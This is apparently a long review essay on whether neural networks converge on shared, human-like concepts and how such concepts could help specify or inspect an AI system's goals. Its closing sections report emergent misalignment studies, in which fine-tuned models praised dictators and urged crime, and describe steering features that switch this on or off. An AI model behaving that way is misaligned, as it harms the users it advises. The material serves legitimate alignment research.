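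For alignment, whether a network uses the information it shares with others matters more than how much it shares. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's internal activity whether that model would answer correctly. On other models, the classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models had only a little of this information in common. Removing the relevant directions from a model's activity changed 1.5% of its answers, or 5.5% in a version of the test with more problems. A shared representation of "tree" could likewise exist in an AI system without affecting what the system does to trees.

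The models' similarity also fell sharply with depth, from an average CKA of 0.875 in the layers before the classifier could first predict success to 0.274 in the layers after that point. The models appear to be much more similar in how they represent a question than in how they answer it.

### Whether networks learn the same features

The measures so far compare how networks arrange whole sets of inputs. A more direct test of shared concepts is to break each representation into features, such as "has leaves" or "is red", and check whether different networks have the same ones. This test relies on the linear representation hypothesis, under which a representation is roughly a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input.

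Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, proposed that this structure is what networks have in common. In their model, the representation of an input *X* is

*f*(*X*) = *A*(*Z*(*X*) ⊙ *M*) + η

*Z*(*X*) is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the input has. It is the same for every network, but the other terms vary. *M* gives the strength of each attribute, *A* gives its direction, η is noise, and ⊙ means that each attribute is multiplied by its strength.

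This model would explain why different networks place the same items near each other but at different distances. An oak and a beech share many attributes, so they should be close together in any network with little noise and little overlap between directions. But one network might give height twice the weight that another does, which would change the distances. Bangachev and colleagues prove a version of this for cases where noise and overlap are small.

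To test the idea, they used sparse autoencoders to extract features from 24 models that handle text, images or both. Each autoencoder learned 16,384 features, with 32 to 128 active for any one input. Neighbour overlap was usually higher for these features than for the original representations, especially between text and image models. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models that handle the same kind of data.

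They also matched the features of two models one to one, choosing the pairing that gave the highest total correlation. As a control, they did the same after shuffling the inputs. The real correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the average for shuffled inputs, so it is almost impossible that the models' features are unrelated. But this doesn't show what share of the features have a close counterpart, since even a modest correlation can be that far from chance in a large dataset. Huh and colleagues also cite a 2023 study that found individual neurons, called "Rosetta neurons", that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision networks.

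A sparse autoencoder feature may respond to several unrelated things or take over part of another feature's role, and earlier research found that these autoencoders don't recover a unique set of basic units. Two networks could therefore have the same concepts while their autoencoders divide them up differently, so a failure to find matching features is hard to interpret. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity (2026)* points out that most such methods assume that all observations come from one underlying space and that learning recovers it, and that dictionary methods such as sparse autoencoders also assume that only a few concepts apply to any one observation. Researchers who use these methods to look for shared concepts therefore assume some of what they hope to find.

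Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn each text into a single list of numbers, have more similar representations of common words than of rare ones. The difference between representations was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as it would be if it came from having too few examples. If the same pattern holds for concepts, networks' representations will differ most for unusual ones. The models had at most four billion parameters, so much larger ones may differ less on rare words.

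### Stitching together models of the world

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict what a scene will look like after a robot or simulated object moves. Each network had a fixed vision component and a six-layer predictor trained on that component's output. The vision component was one of three transformers trained in different ways (DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE) or ResNet, which has an older, convolutional architecture.

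Li and colleagues compared the predictors with one that used DINOv2 and planned well across five simulated tasks. As the predictors that used SigLIP and MAE trained, their neighbour overlap with this reference rose in most tasks. They had not simply inherited this similarity from their vision components, because overlap was usually lower after the first round of training than between the vision components, and then often rose again. Overlap did not keep rising steadily with much longer training.

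The predictor that used ResNet stayed far from the others, which is evidence against convergence across very different learners. But it also planned worst in most of the tasks, so a defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could reply that it was not capable enough to converge. The other three predictors did converge, but this is a fairly easy case because all the predictors had the same architecture and objective.

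Li and colleagues then stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and measured how often planning with the combined predictor succeeded.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in a maze | Success in a task with a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
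| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

Translation between networks may work in only one direction, as with Alice and Bob. In the task with a wall, MAE's late layers could use the output of DINOv2's early layers, but the reverse combination almost never worked. Neighbour overlap and CKA can't reveal this difference because they give the same score in both directions. Li and colleagues think MAE's early layers lack information that the other networks need for planning, and an adapter can't supply missing information.

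### Translation without paired examples

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method for translating between the embeddings of different text models. An embedding is the list of numbers a model produces for a whole passage. Vec2vec receives a million embeddings from each of two models. The two sets come from different passages, and the method receives no information about which embeddings have similar meanings. Quine's translator, by contrast, could see the rabbit when the speaker said "Gavagai".

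Each model has an adapter that maps its embeddings into a shared space and another that maps them back out. While the translator learns, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator adjusts until the second network can't reliably tell them apart. The translations then resemble the other model's embeddings overall, but individual translations may still have the wrong meaning. Jha and colleagues therefore also required that an embedding return to where it started after going to the other space and back, and that two passages be about as similar after translation as before. The method can work only if the two models arrange meanings in similar shapes that aren't too symmetrical. A perfectly round cloud of points, for example, would look the same after any rotation, so there would be no way to identify the right one.

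For four pairs of models, the table gives the share of translations whose closest match among 8,192 candidate passages was the correct one. The method was trained only on search queries and answers from Wikipedia.

| Models | Queries and Wikipedia answers, no translation | Queries and Wikipedia answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to Granite | 0% | 99% | 98% | 51% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
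| Granite to GTE | 0% | 95% | 95% | 8% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results in the first three rows are impressive for familiar kinds of text, because the models' representations did not match before translation and even methods given the full list of candidates failed to match them. The result in the last row is much less impressive, because the representations of GTE and Stella already matched without translation.

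Translation was much less accurate for medical records, except between models that were already similar. From GTR to E5, accuracy fell from 84% on the familiar texts to 1% on the records, even though the average cosine similarity between a translated embedding and the correct one only fell from 0.83 to 0.82. Medical records resemble one another, so a translated embedding can be close to the correct one and still be closer to hundreds of wrong ones. An overseer trying to identify which patient an AI system was representing would learn almost nothing from a similarity of 0.82.

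Jha and colleagues base their method on what they call the strong Platonic representation hypothesis, that networks with the same objective and the same kind of data converge closely enough for someone to learn a translation between them without matching examples. This is a stronger claim than the original hypothesis, but it covers fewer networks. All the models in the table learned from human-written text and share the same general architecture. Training vec2vec was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Because vec2vec translates whole passages, its success doesn't show that the models have matching variables for the individual concepts in a passage.

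### What the shared structure represents

Finding that two networks have similar representations doesn't establish what those representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a pattern of activity appears in a network whenever its camera is pointed at an oak or a good plastic copy of one. The network is wrong about the copy if the pattern represents "oak", but not if it represents "oak or plastic oak". Measures based on how representations vary together can't distinguish these two interpretations. Finding the same pattern in a second network wouldn't help either, because that network might also respond to plastic oaks. The paper suggests that a better account would look at how a network uses its representations in tasks.

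Critics also question what networks are supposed to converge on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis (2026)* accepts that networks for different kinds of data have similarly structured representations, but finds no good reason to call that structure Platonic. It argues that representations can't converge on reality or on the probability distribution over events in it, because neither is a representation. They could at most converge on the same knowledge of that distribution, which Huh and colleagues don't describe.

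Huh and colleagues do offer a more specific candidate, a table that records how much more often any two things occur together than they would by chance:

log [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*))]

Under some training objectives, the similarity between two representations would match this quantity, up to a constant, if the network had no limits. Bangachev and colleagues object that the table may differ between datasets, and between text and images. They add that it would cover billions of items, while each representation contains only a few thousand numbers. The representations could match the table only if it had a very simple structure, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that it does.

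*An Ontology of Representations*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that networks are converging on the statistics of the world at human scale, and that optimistic conclusions about alignment are premature. Convergence at that scale might be enough for someone who wants a system to share her everyday concepts, such as that of an oak, since those concepts apply at that scale. But the networks in these experiments learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote. A system that learned mainly from molecular simulations or from its own experiments might form quite different concepts, and none of these comparisons includes such a system.

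## Whether machines form the concepts humans use

Two networks could agree perfectly about which things belong together and still group them differently than people do, which would not help the oak's owner. Psychologists have long studied human concepts by asking people to compare and sort things, and researchers can now give networks the same tasks.

### The odd one out

In one common task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object affects which similarities matter, so an oak and a trout go together when the third object is a lorry, but not when it is a beech. A public dataset contains 4.7 million such choices by about 12,000 people, covering 1,854 everyday objects.

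To find the concepts behind the choices, a program gives each object a score of zero or more on each of several dozen dimensions. It calculates the similarity *s* of two objects by multiplying their scores on each dimension and adding up the results. The predicted chance that people will pair objects *i* and *j*, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is

P(*k* is the odd one out) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)]

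If an oak and a beech both scored 1.5 on one dimension and zero on the rest, and a lorry scored zero on that dimension, the lorry would be the odd one out 83% of the time. The program starts with random scores and adjusts them to fit the choices, while keeping most scores at or near zero. The program doesn't label the dimensions, so researchers look at the objects with the highest scores on each one and add a label such as "plant".

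In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two AI systems the same 4.7 million questions about objects. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and short definitions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each system to match the 66 that earlier work had found for people.

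| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | |
| Objects that the dimensions place in the right one of 18 categories | 83% | 78% | 87% |
| Dimensions needed per object to explain nearly all the choices | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 | 7 to 13 |

All three sets include dimensions for animals, food and technology. The human set also has dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things, which the systems mostly lack, while the systems' sets separate livestock from wild animals and vegetables from fruit. ChatGPT-3.5 could hardly have used colour, since it was given only names and definitions. The threshold for a match, a correlation of 0.4, is fairly low, because at that level one set of scores accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.

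A language model's answers may not reflect its own concepts, because it learns from text in which people compare things and may partly be predicting what a person would choose. Du and colleagues checked this on Qwen2-VL, an open model whose internal activity they could examine. The pattern of similarities in its answers correlated with the human pattern at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for the activity of its vision component. The human-like concepts might be in the language part of the network, which this comparison left out. For the text-only model Llama 3.1, the correlations for answers and internal activity were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49.

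Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, worked entirely from the internal activity of VGG-16, an older image classifier. For each set of three images, they treated the two with the most similar activity as the pair the network would choose as most alike. From 20 million of these simulated choices they obtained 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. The network's overall pattern of similarities between images correlated with the human pattern at 0.55. Correlations between individual dimensions reached 0.80 for the best-matched pairs and declined gradually across the rest.

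Raters judged most of the human dimensions to be about what things are, while the network's were more often about how things look or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. One VGG-16 dimension seemed to represent animals, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high. The usual checks had missed such differences. For example, the images that researchers generated to maximise each dimension fitted the human labels. The differences showed up only when the network's scores were compared directly with the human scores.

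Agreement also varies with the subject. According to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), concepts related to food and animals are easy to recover from vision networks, but the match is weak for sports-related and royal objects. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o made the same odd-one-out choice as people about materials 47% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Because people aren't perfectly consistent, even an ideal predictor would match only about 67% of individual human choices in the dataset of everyday objects.

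### Categories and their typical members

People agree that robins and penguins are both birds, but they consider robins more typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models share both the categories and these judgments of typicality. They tested more than 40 models, with up to 72 billion parameters, using three classic psychology studies from the 1970s that together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

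A standard algorithm sorted each model's representations of the items into as many groups as people use. The researchers scored agreement with the human categories on a scale where chance gives 0 and identical groups give 1. The models averaged about 0.45 for representations of single words without context, and about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, much older methods that learn from which words occur near each other, did about as well as modern language models. Most models correlated only weakly (below 0.2) with human ratings of how typical each item is of its category, although this result is for words without context.

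Shani and colleagues also compared how efficiently people and models group things. Their score, for which lower is better, adds the information that a grouping preserves about individual items to the spread of items within each group:

*L* = I(*X*; *C*) + β × (average squared distance from an item to its group's centre)

Here *X* is the item, *C* is its group, and β sets how much the spread matters. They found that models come closer to the best possible trade-off, while human categories look inefficient. They suggest that people keep distinctions that are useful in varied situations, even if those distinctions take more space to store. If so, this weakens the argument that minds share concepts because everyone settles on the most efficient summary.

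The comparison may favour the models, though, because the distances in the formula come from a model's representations, while the people in the old studies supplied only categories and ratings. A grouping that makes sense to people can therefore score badly because a network arranges things differently. For example, suppose network A places the vehicles from the previous section between its trees and its fish, and β is 1. Trees, vehicles and fish as three groups score 1.8. Living things and vehicles as two groups score 67.8, slightly worse than putting all six things in one group. That score reflects how network A arranges the six things and doesn't show that "living thing" is a wasteful concept.

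Language models match people most closely on concepts that depend least on the body. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared human and model ratings of about 4,400 concepts. An earlier paper on the same number of concepts, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agreed strongly with people in non-sensorimotor domains and less in sensory and motor ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and its gains were associated with its additional training on images. The benefit seemed to extend to touch.

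However, these systems can evidently recognise objects in images without seeing them as people do. In clinical tests described in the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini recognised objects very well but were bad at comparing line lengths or unfamiliar shapes.

### Comparisons with the brain

Brain recordings let researchers compare concepts without relying on the answers people or models give. Researchers usually give a person and a network the same sentences, then train a linear map to predict the person's brain activity from the network's. The better the prediction, the higher the network's "brain score".

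*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 such studies that used fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. The review examined whether the factors that supposedly make networks converge also make them more like brains. In one study, brain-similarity scores rose with the logarithm of model size. In others, models that combined text with images or sound generally scored higher than models with one kind of input. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by an average of 6% in one study, but made no significant difference in another that controlled for model size.

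The reviewers conclude that larger and more capable models tend to match the brain better, but two of the studies they cover make this doubtful. Larger models have longer lists of numbers, which give a linear map more variables to fit with. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the benefit of size shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Brain scores therefore suggest that networks and brains share some structure, but don't reliably show that they share more of it as networks become more capable.

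The choice of method also affects how closely the models' dimensions appear to match brain recordings. When Du and colleagues compared patterns of similarity, ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's about 85%. When they used the dimensions to predict the activity of small patches of brain directly, ChatGPT-3.5's did 90% as well as the human ones, and Gemini's nearly 100%.

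In *The Platonic Brain* (2026), Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues studied 14 networks, from five families, that learn from EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity taken at the scalp). They used recordings of six people who watched 180 minutes of a television comedy. Within each family, the networks that better captured general features of the signal, such as its strength in different frequency bands, were also more similar to networks from other families. The number of parameters did not consistently matter.

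Waehner and colleagues also compared the EEG networks with language models that read captions of the same scenes. EEG networks that captured the signal better arranged the moments overall more like the language models did, but did not consistently share more nearest neighbours with them. Gröger and colleagues had found nearly the reverse for images and text, where only agreement on neighbours held up after calibration. Waehner and colleagues suggest that low-level sensory features determine which moments of EEG look most alike, while meaning shows up weakly across the whole recording. They didn't test this explanation, and their sample was small, with six viewers of one programme.

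### Whether the agreement comes from the human record

Most of these networks learned from text and photographs that people made, and even a satellite image depends on someone's choice of wavelengths and resolution. The networks might therefore share human concepts because people had already used those concepts to organise the training data. If so, their agreement is evidence about the data rather than the world.

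Several of the findings above fit this explanation. Counting which words occur together recovers human categories about as well as a modern language model does, so the categories must be easy to find in the text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations learned from text alone predict human judgements and match brain activity. Differences in the text also affect what networks learn. In one study in the fMRI review, networks trained on different languages arranged meanings similarly once the arrangements were rotated to line up, but the match was closer for related languages.

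*The Concept of Representation in ML* also draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea's account of what representations are about. According to Shea, an internal state gets its content partly from what it helped the system do successfully as it learned, and partly from how the rest of the system uses it. A language model succeeds in its initial training by predicting text, so its state for "oak" could represent oaks, or only the way people write about them. If a pruning robot's corresponding state had guided thousands of successful cuts, there would be a stronger case that it represents the tree.

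Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that the human record isn't arbitrary. People learned to talk about trees because trees exist, stay in one place and have parts that move and die together. A network that learns those regularities from text is learning about the world secondhand. This reply is strongest for concepts that people have tested by acting on them. For example, a farmer who sorts plants badly loses crops. The reply is weaker for concepts such as justice or royalty, which may have little basis outside that record.

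Someone who cares only about the next few years might not need to settle this question. If developers keep training systems on human data, those systems will probably keep many human concepts, whatever the cause. But this would depend on how companies currently build AI systems, and it could change if, for example, systems came to learn mainly from one another.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to vary the human record while the world stays the same. They could place sonar devices at random points in a wood and train a network only to predict the next echo, with no text, labels or photographs. Tree trunks reflect sound, so the echoes could reveal trees. If the network developed a variable for individual trees and grouped them roughly as people do, the human record would be a poor explanation. A failure to distinguish red leaves from green would prove nothing, because sonar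 cannot detect colour. The researchers would also need an untrained network as a control.

The opposite experiment would give a network human-style descriptions whose words group things badly. In a simulated forest with known causes, the text could use one word for oaks in the north and beeches in the south, and another for the remaining trees. A network trained on both the text and raw sensor data would probably learn these odd words. The experiment would test whether it also learned the concepts "oak" and "beech", which have no words in the text but would improve its predictions of the sensor data.

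No study described here does either experiment. The EEG networks come closest, because they grew more alike as they improved, even though nobody writes or frames brain waves. But this is still only similarity among machines, and people chose the electrodes and the recordings. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025) treats language models as a way to study the related question of how much of a human concept comes from language and how much from the senses.

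### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, so its concepts can't have come from human data, apart from the rules of chess. It also plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues used it to test whether people can learn new concepts from a machine.

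They looked for concepts in the form of directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that separate lines of play it prefers from lines it considers and rejects. They then kept only the concepts that were both new and teachable. A concept counted as new if AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than human games did. It counted as teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on positions that illustrated the concept, chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions.

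Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated some of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in them, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions, though the size of the improvement varied. The sample is small, and some of the improvement could come from practice with AlphaZero's general style. Finding the same moves also doesn't prove that a grandmaster and the program share a concept, since Mahner and colleagues found that people and networks often make the same choice for different reasons.

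Even so, the experiment is evidence that people can learn some machine concepts that are new to them. This supports Wentworth's weaker claim that capable minds can learn one another's concepts. The experiment doesn't show what share of a machine's concepts people could learn, because the second filter removed those that even another version of AlphaZero failed to pick up. Chess also makes translating concepts easier than most subjects would, because the players and the program start with the same board, pieces and aim. An AI system that manages a forest might divide it into different parts than people do.

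### The expectation of alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects powerful AI systems to think in concepts very unlike human ones. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that even GPT-3's internal workings are probably so alien that researchers who could read them would be able to translate little into human thought. If he is right, an overseer can't rely on finding a variable in the system that matches her concept of "healthy".

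Yudkowsky gave a more detailed view in a 2024 reply to Wentworth on LessWrong. He expected some overlap for concepts that only help to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find an AI system with distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap for concepts about what one can do with things, and least for concepts whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own makeup, such as "easy to understand", since what is easy varies from mind to mind. He places human values and the willingness to accept correction in this last group, so the concepts that matter most for alignment would be the hardest to translate.

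Present evidence fits the first part of this view but does little to support or refute the rest. Networks share many human concepts of everyday objects, at least roughly. The match is weaker for sensory and motor concepts, which is consistent with the second part, but lack of bodily experience would also explain it, and training on images seems to reduce the gap. Language models' ratings of emotional words agree well with human ratings, but this need not count against the third part, because a system can predict how people rate the word "cruel" without using any such concept in its own decisions.

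The comparisons also don't show a trend towards alien concepts as systems improve. Agreement with human categories hardly depends on size, and the effect of size on brain scores is disputed. However, Yudkowsky's prediction concerns systems whose general capabilities exceed people's, and the most detailed comparisons used ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and VGG-16, all far weaker than current systems. Shani and colleagues could study only models whose internal representations are public, which excluded the leading commercial ones. AlphaZero is better than people at chess, and grandmasters were able to learn some of its concepts that were new to them, but nothing in chess resembles a human value.

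A more informative study would track concepts such as harm, consent and permission across successive generations of models, comparing the concept each model describes when asked with the one that guides its choices. Yudkowsky's view implies that as models become more capable, the concepts guiding their choices should diverge from human usage, even if their descriptions stay close to it.

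## Using shared concepts to specify and inspect an AI's goals

Even if an AI system shares the oak owner's concept of a healthy tree, she still has to make that concept the system's goal, or at least find out whether it already is. Wentworth has suggested several ways shared concepts could help. Training might make the right concept the system's goal without anyone arranging it, engineers might connect the system's planning to the concept by hand, or researchers might use the concept to work out what a network's internal activity represents.

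### Alignment by default

*Alignment By Default* describes a possible two-stage training process. First, a network learns to predict a large amount of data and thereby forms a simple representation of what people care about, such as one neuron or one direction of activity. Developers then use feedback about what people want to train a system that can draw on this network. The feedback is only a proxy, like the owner's ratings of photographs. But the system can easily get good ratings by using the representation of health it already has, and if the ratings are noisy enough, it may never learn that health and ratings differ.

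Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that the first stage works, and a 10–20% chance that the second works if the first does. He gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term, when the aligned system would have to help design its successors. He thought the most likely failure was that developers would try many systems and keep the ones that only looked aligned.

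The post gives the 70% for the claim that a broad class of predictive systems will contain a simple representation of "human values". But Wentworth later explained that he was confident only about the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people. The 70% was for the claim that these inputs are natural abstractions, together with the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, and by then he would have given this at least 85%. He was much less sure that values themselves are natural abstractions, because cultures disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree. Neither figure is the probability that a system will pursue what people value.

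The second stage works only if the feedback is good enough to identify health but too poor to reveal how the owner produces her ratings. Wentworth acknowledged that no level of feedback quality may meet both conditions. Suppose each rating is "good" or "bad", and the system chooses the explanation with the shortest total length, including a list of the ratings it gets wrong. Suppose also that, because the system already represents health, describing the rating process takes 25 bits more than describing health, and that the two explanations disagree about one photograph in a hundred.

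If a tenth of the ratings are wrong at random, each photograph on which the explanations disagree provides, on average, about 2.5 bits of evidence for the rating process. Ten such photographs outweigh the 25 bits, and the owner supplies ten in about 1,000 ratings. If 40% of the ratings are wrong, she can supply about 21,000 before the system switches. But the extra noise also raises, by the same factor, the number of ratings the system needs to learn that they concern health rather than, say, size. In this example, noise delays the start and end of the window in the same proportion.

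A commenter made the more basic objection that a network that predicts people well will also represent what various groups say about values, and that those representations will fit the feedback better than a representation of the values themselves. Wentworth replied that natural abstractions form a roughly discrete set. But he agreed that most proxies are probably closer to some natural abstraction than to human values, because most simple proxies are terrible. His example was what people on Twitter call ethical.

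### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposed that engineers find the internal concept that matches the goal they want, find the process the system uses to search for plans, and rewire that process to use the concept as its target. This would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training produces a system whose goal differs from the one its developers trained it for, but engineers would still have to choose the right goal.

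The proposal assumes that the system has a suitable concept and that its search can accept a new target. Wentworth expected that engineers would have to write the target in terms of the system's own concepts rather than pick it from a list. He also expected that they would have to repeat the rewiring during training so that a misaligned system does not develop first. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express this way than "human values". The post *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that even if a system has concepts for what people care about, those concepts could be very fuzzy.

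Much of the discussion concerned the search. One commenter pointed out that a system limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It may compare ten or a million, in which case most of its skill lies in coming up with them. If it learned to do that for its old goal, giving it a new target may not help much. A tree-care system that had learned to suggest flattering camera angles would still suggest them after the rewiring, and could only choose the angle that was best for the tree. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which searches quickly because it has specialised ways of judging who is winning. These would be useless for a new goal such as having as many pawns as possible.

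Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. Someone planning a route through a maze can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance as a rough guide, whatever the destination. He also argued that people have a search process that accepts new targets. His example was a colleague whose tasks had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas.

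The first commenter then asked what happens to the part of the system that sets these targets. Wentworth replied that engineers should replace only the overall target and let the system set its own subgoals. The commenter accepted that a trained system could be built this way, but still expected real systems to depend mostly on habits suited to their training. Wentworth's post gives no example of a trained network in which anyone has located a general search process, so this step remains unproven even for systems that clearly share human concepts.

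### Matching internal variables to things outside

Interpretation requires less, because researchers only have to establish what a variable inside a network represents. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies mediation and redundancy to this task. Suppose Alice explains a long series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while a neural network has learned to predict the same numbers in some complicated way. As with Carol's coin, the first hundred rolls are independent of the next hundred given the bias, and either hundred gives a fairly good estimate of the bias.

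Researchers would look for directions of activity in the network that also make the two sets of rolls independent once the activity along them is known. The theorem about Alice and Bob implies that these directions contain approximately all the information in the bias, though they may contain more. If researchers can also estimate the activity along them from either set of a hundred rolls alone, the directions contain little else, and they match Alice's concept.

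This gives a test that doesn't depend on a researcher's impression that a neuron responds to trees. It works only where the network and the person make nearly the same predictions, and only for concepts that satisfy both conditions. Everyday concepts seem to need more complicated structures made from several natural latents, which the post describes as work in progress. Even if a variable represents health, separate evidence is needed to show that the system wants health. A system could represent what the owner means by "healthy" the way a historian represents what people once meant by "witch". The post similarly warns that a system must connect its own goals to the concept, not merely track "quoted human concepts".

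### Emergent misalignment

Each of these uses would be more plausible if networks contained broad evaluative concepts that affect their behavior. Some of the best evidence for such concepts comes from training that made language models behave badly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them a little further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the effect appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

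In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones didn't. For example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers also caused misalignment, although a reward contains far less information than a written answer.

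Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause. They selected the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models. They added each one to the original model's activity and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest usually responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Adding it to GPT-4o's activity caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity suppressed them.

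These results are relevant to the second stage of alignment by default. The data rewarded only bad advice about one subject, but training apparently strengthened a broader concept the network already had. Training on a narrow subject also reduced misalignment. In a misaligned model, 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1%, and 120 examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%.

However, the toxic persona feature represents a type of character rather than what people value, and steering with it produces answers in the style of a comic villain. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. The experiment also doesn't test whether a system trained on a proxy would learn what the proxy was meant to measure, because the developers wanted the wrong answers they trained the model to give.

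*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version after training on bad advice. Before being trained on bad advice, the version without safety training scored 7% for misalignment because of a few narrow habits.

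### Directions shared between misaligned models

Nadaf looked for the relevant concept before any harmful training. He gave a model with 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) the same written answer twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was identical, differences in the model's activity while processing it reflected the description of the speaker. These differences pointed in similar directions across four unrelated subjects, with an overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

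He then removed or added these directions and counted broadly misaligned answers. The controls used random directions, except in the last row, where the control was ordinary training.

| Change to the model | Misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training on bad advice, with nothing removed | 27.7% | |
| Directions removed from the activity throughout that training | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Directions added to the original model | Up to 45.4% | None |
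| Directions removed only after training | 36% fewer | About the same as before |
| Directions removed from the updates to the weights | 26.6% | 26.7% |

Models trained separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports also changed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random changes. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism within one network, but all three models started from the same weights, so we can infer little about whether networks trained from scratch would form the same concept.

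The treatment in the second row had a large drawback, because it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. The model's score for following the training data fell from 0.90 to zero. Removing the directions may have erased the model's concept of a bad adviser along with the behaviour. Nadaf also did not reproduce Betley and colleagues' finding that insecure code leads to more misaligned answers than educational code. The insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version to 4.5–8.0%. The expected difference appeared only in a measure of how the first training step shifted the probabilities of misaligned answers.

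*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared four open models before and after training. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misaligned in up to 62% of cases, and steering the other way brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misalignment. A search of a million web documents for the source of these features turned up recurring stories about villains and domination. The concept of an evil character probably comes from human writing, so its presence in four models is weak evidence that other kinds of learners would form it.

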